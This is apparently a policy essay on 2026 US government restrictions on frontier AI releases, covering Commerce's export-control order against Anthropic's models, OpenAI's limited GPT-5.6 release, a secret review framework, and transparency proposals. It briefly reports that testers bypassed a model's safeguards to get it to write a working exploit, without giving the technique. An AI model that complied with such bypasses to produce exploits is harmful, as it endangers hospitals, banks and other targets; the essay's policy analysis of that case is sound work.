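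The published evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials at first described the bypass only verbally. It also reports that when it repeated the Amazon tests, older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass added almost no marginal risk over models already on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Commerce could have argued that a better bypass might expose the model's full abilities, but that argument doesn't appear in the published accounts of its letter.

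Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the official defence of the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress therefore did not learn what the assessors had concluded about this model.

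The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered foreign nationals from every country but cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under either the rule or the statute, Commerce needed to show that letting a foreigner use the model amounts to exporting it. But a user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

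Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

A customer, Legion Legaltech, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the models came back through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a term that could refer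 to the fixed bypass or to almost anything else.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It objected to making this the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The public got the model 13 days later, on 9 July.

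Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices requested the limit because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that the administration approved customers case by case.

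Accounts of how the episode ended also differ. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration approved the release after CAISI had tested the model. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) couldn't immediately verify the approval.

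The official was right that the executive order didn't require permission. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't entirely free to refuse, although Axios' source says the company was already working with officials before the Anthropic order.

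The delay at least led to some changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI had placed the model below its own Critical threshold for hacking. The government may have applied a stricter threshold or measured something different, and outsiders can't tell which.

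### The secret framework

The White House said it had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor's *View* adds that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. The executive order didn't require this secrecy, since it describes the benchmarking process as classified but the framework only as voluntary.

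The framework's scope is known only from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the framework covers only closed frontier models and exempts open ones, whose weights anyone can download. If that is correct, the government reviews only the releases that developers can still withdraw. The exemption may be sensible while open models are less capable, but somebody should have to defend it in public. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

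In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place.

The testing centre became less open too. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, by then renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. This might bring the centre more money and attention, but it makes it harder to believe that the centre's findings are independent.

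On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates apply to the companies' controls, not to the government's review of their models.

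### How the three restrictions compare

| Test | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | Review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Commerce, on doubtful legal authority | OpenAI, at the White House's request | NSA director decides which models are covered; developers choose whether to take part |
| Stated level of acceptable risk | None | None | None published |
| Published reasons | National security, without details | A government request; the "Mythos-like" reason came from an unnamed source | General aims in the order |
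| Route of challenge | Negotiation; a customer's lawsuit | OpenAI could refuse, with some risk of retaliation | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Outcome | Controls lifted after 18 days | Public release after 13 days | In use, and secret when last reported |

A defender of the government can make a good case for acting quickly. Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose an official learns that someone has bypassed the safeguards of such a model and obtained a working exploit. She can't hold a consultation before acting, and describing the technique before the developer has blocked it would help criminals. She has more democratic authority than Anthropic's unelected board, because she works for an elected president. Both restrictions also lasted only a short time and were easy to reverse.

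But this defence applies only to a few days in June. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique and published its own account, and Commerce could have published its reasons then. Urgency can't explain keeping the framework secret in August, because the framework had a 60-day timetable.

In another defence, Semafor's columnist argues that the science of testing is too immature for there to be much of a standard to hide, and that the government may want to keep a head start in cyber offence and defence to itself. He may be right on both points. But if there is barely a standard, officials are using their discretion, and people need to know that before they can decide whether to trust the officials' judgment.

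An elected president has a better claim than a developer to decide what risks the public should bear, but his election doesn't give his officials powers that Congress never granted. Similarly, a telecoms regulator can't withdraw a hospital tool just because the regulator's risk estimate is sound. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had doubts about the officials' authority. Their letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked 12 questions, including whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for interagency review and public notice, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade it to restore access. Kessler later partly answered the first of these, testifying that the kind of letter Commerce used doesn't necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do.

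Nearly everyone can accept protecting hospitals and banks from hackers as a reason for restrictions, but the order against Anthropic didn't fit that reason. Its terms would have barred a hospital security engineer in Canada while letting an American criminal keep his access, because export law distinguishes people by nationality. The people who defend against hackers may have lost the most. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

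Access was unequal even after the government began to relax the restrictions. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos for organisations on an attached list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these organisations as major US firms and government agencies. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that agencies should help to get such tools. Without published criteria, a rural hospital cannot find out why it isn't on a list or how to get onto one.

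Of the three restrictions, the GPT-5.6 request does best on these tests. It resembles the staged release that a majority of the three citizens supported, it was short, and it led OpenAI to improve something. The order against Anthropic does worst, even if the danger was real, because nobody outside the government could verify the danger.

### De Mooy's five questions

On 5 August, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed a test for whatever framework emerged, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026). She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about how the review works. The table compares her remedies with what officials have said or put in the order.

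| Question | Official position | De Mooy's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark | Publish the types of capability, the standard of evidence and the process |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days; the order doesn't mention extensions | A maximum period, a fixed list of outcomes, and release when time runs out |
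| Who gets early access? | The government and the developer select "trusted partners" | Published eligibility criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Written reasons, a path out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework | Yearly figures, and prompt notice of any restriction |

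Most of these official positions come from an order that Trump signed two months before De Mooy wrote, and none of them is a reply to her. The White House didn't respond when CBS News asked about the framework in September.

She answers the secrecy argument by saying that export controls solved this problem long ago. For decades, the government published the encryption strength or computing performance at which a product needed a licence, and kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same here by announcing, for example, that it reviews any model able to break into a well-protected network without human help, while keeping the test networks secret. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that, at present, developers should expect to have to ask the government whether their model is covered.

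The second remedy, which De Mooy supports, is to let release go ahead when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. As with appeals, this works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for a dangerous model whose weights are about to be published. The review period should also start only when the testers have full access, because otherwise a developer could cut testing short by handing over the model late.

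Publishing selection criteria wouldn't help attackers either, although a full list of partners might show them who has the best defences. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners of each type, and let a hospital that was turned down ask for a review.

On the fourth question, one paragraph in the June letter would have helped a lot. Commerce could have written that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained an exploit, that no other model on the market could produce that exploit, and that Commerce would lift the controls once Anthropic blocked the technique in 95% of attempts. Criminals already knew from the shutdown that something was wrong, so this would have revealed little more. Anthropic could then have used its test results to dispute the claim about other models and asked for a quick independent check. If it lost, it would have known exactly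 what to fix.

De Mooy also wants consequences when officials don't report. They might have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless the legislature renewed it. These consequences matter because a duty to report is worth little if an official can cancel it informally. De Mooy notes that, within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

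But the government could answer all five questions without saying how much risk it accepts. Developers can learn from a published capability threshold when a review will happen, but not how safe a model must be to pass it. The government should also be asked how many additional successful attacks, or what chance of a very large one, it will tolerate from a model released with its safeguards. It could safely publish that level, which Congress could then vote on.

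### Whether the proposed laws would help

De Mooy discusses two federal bills. She says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It would use a published compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so developers would know before training whether the law covered them. Like Koessler and colleagues, she would use such a threshold only as a first filter, since companies can stay just under it or add dangerous abilities afterwards with little extra computation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident.

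Both would give outsiders more information. But as De Mooy describes them, they mainly deal with what developers build and what goes wrong, and most of the defects in June were in how the government behaved. An audit of Anthropic wouldn't have made Commerce give its reasons, and reporting an incident to Congress doesn't explain a restriction to the company or customers it affects. De Mooy's summary of the bills mentions no deadline for a review and no way to appeal. Congress would have to add those duties and say whether export controls apply to the use of a model at all. Otherwise Commerce can send another letter like the one in June, and Kessler has said that companies know it can.

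A later proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would do more to address the first question. Within six months, government scientists and security agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. Developers would no longer choose the safeguards themselves, and anyone could criticise the published requirements. The agencies would still have to state and defend the risk that remains at each level after the safeguards are applied.
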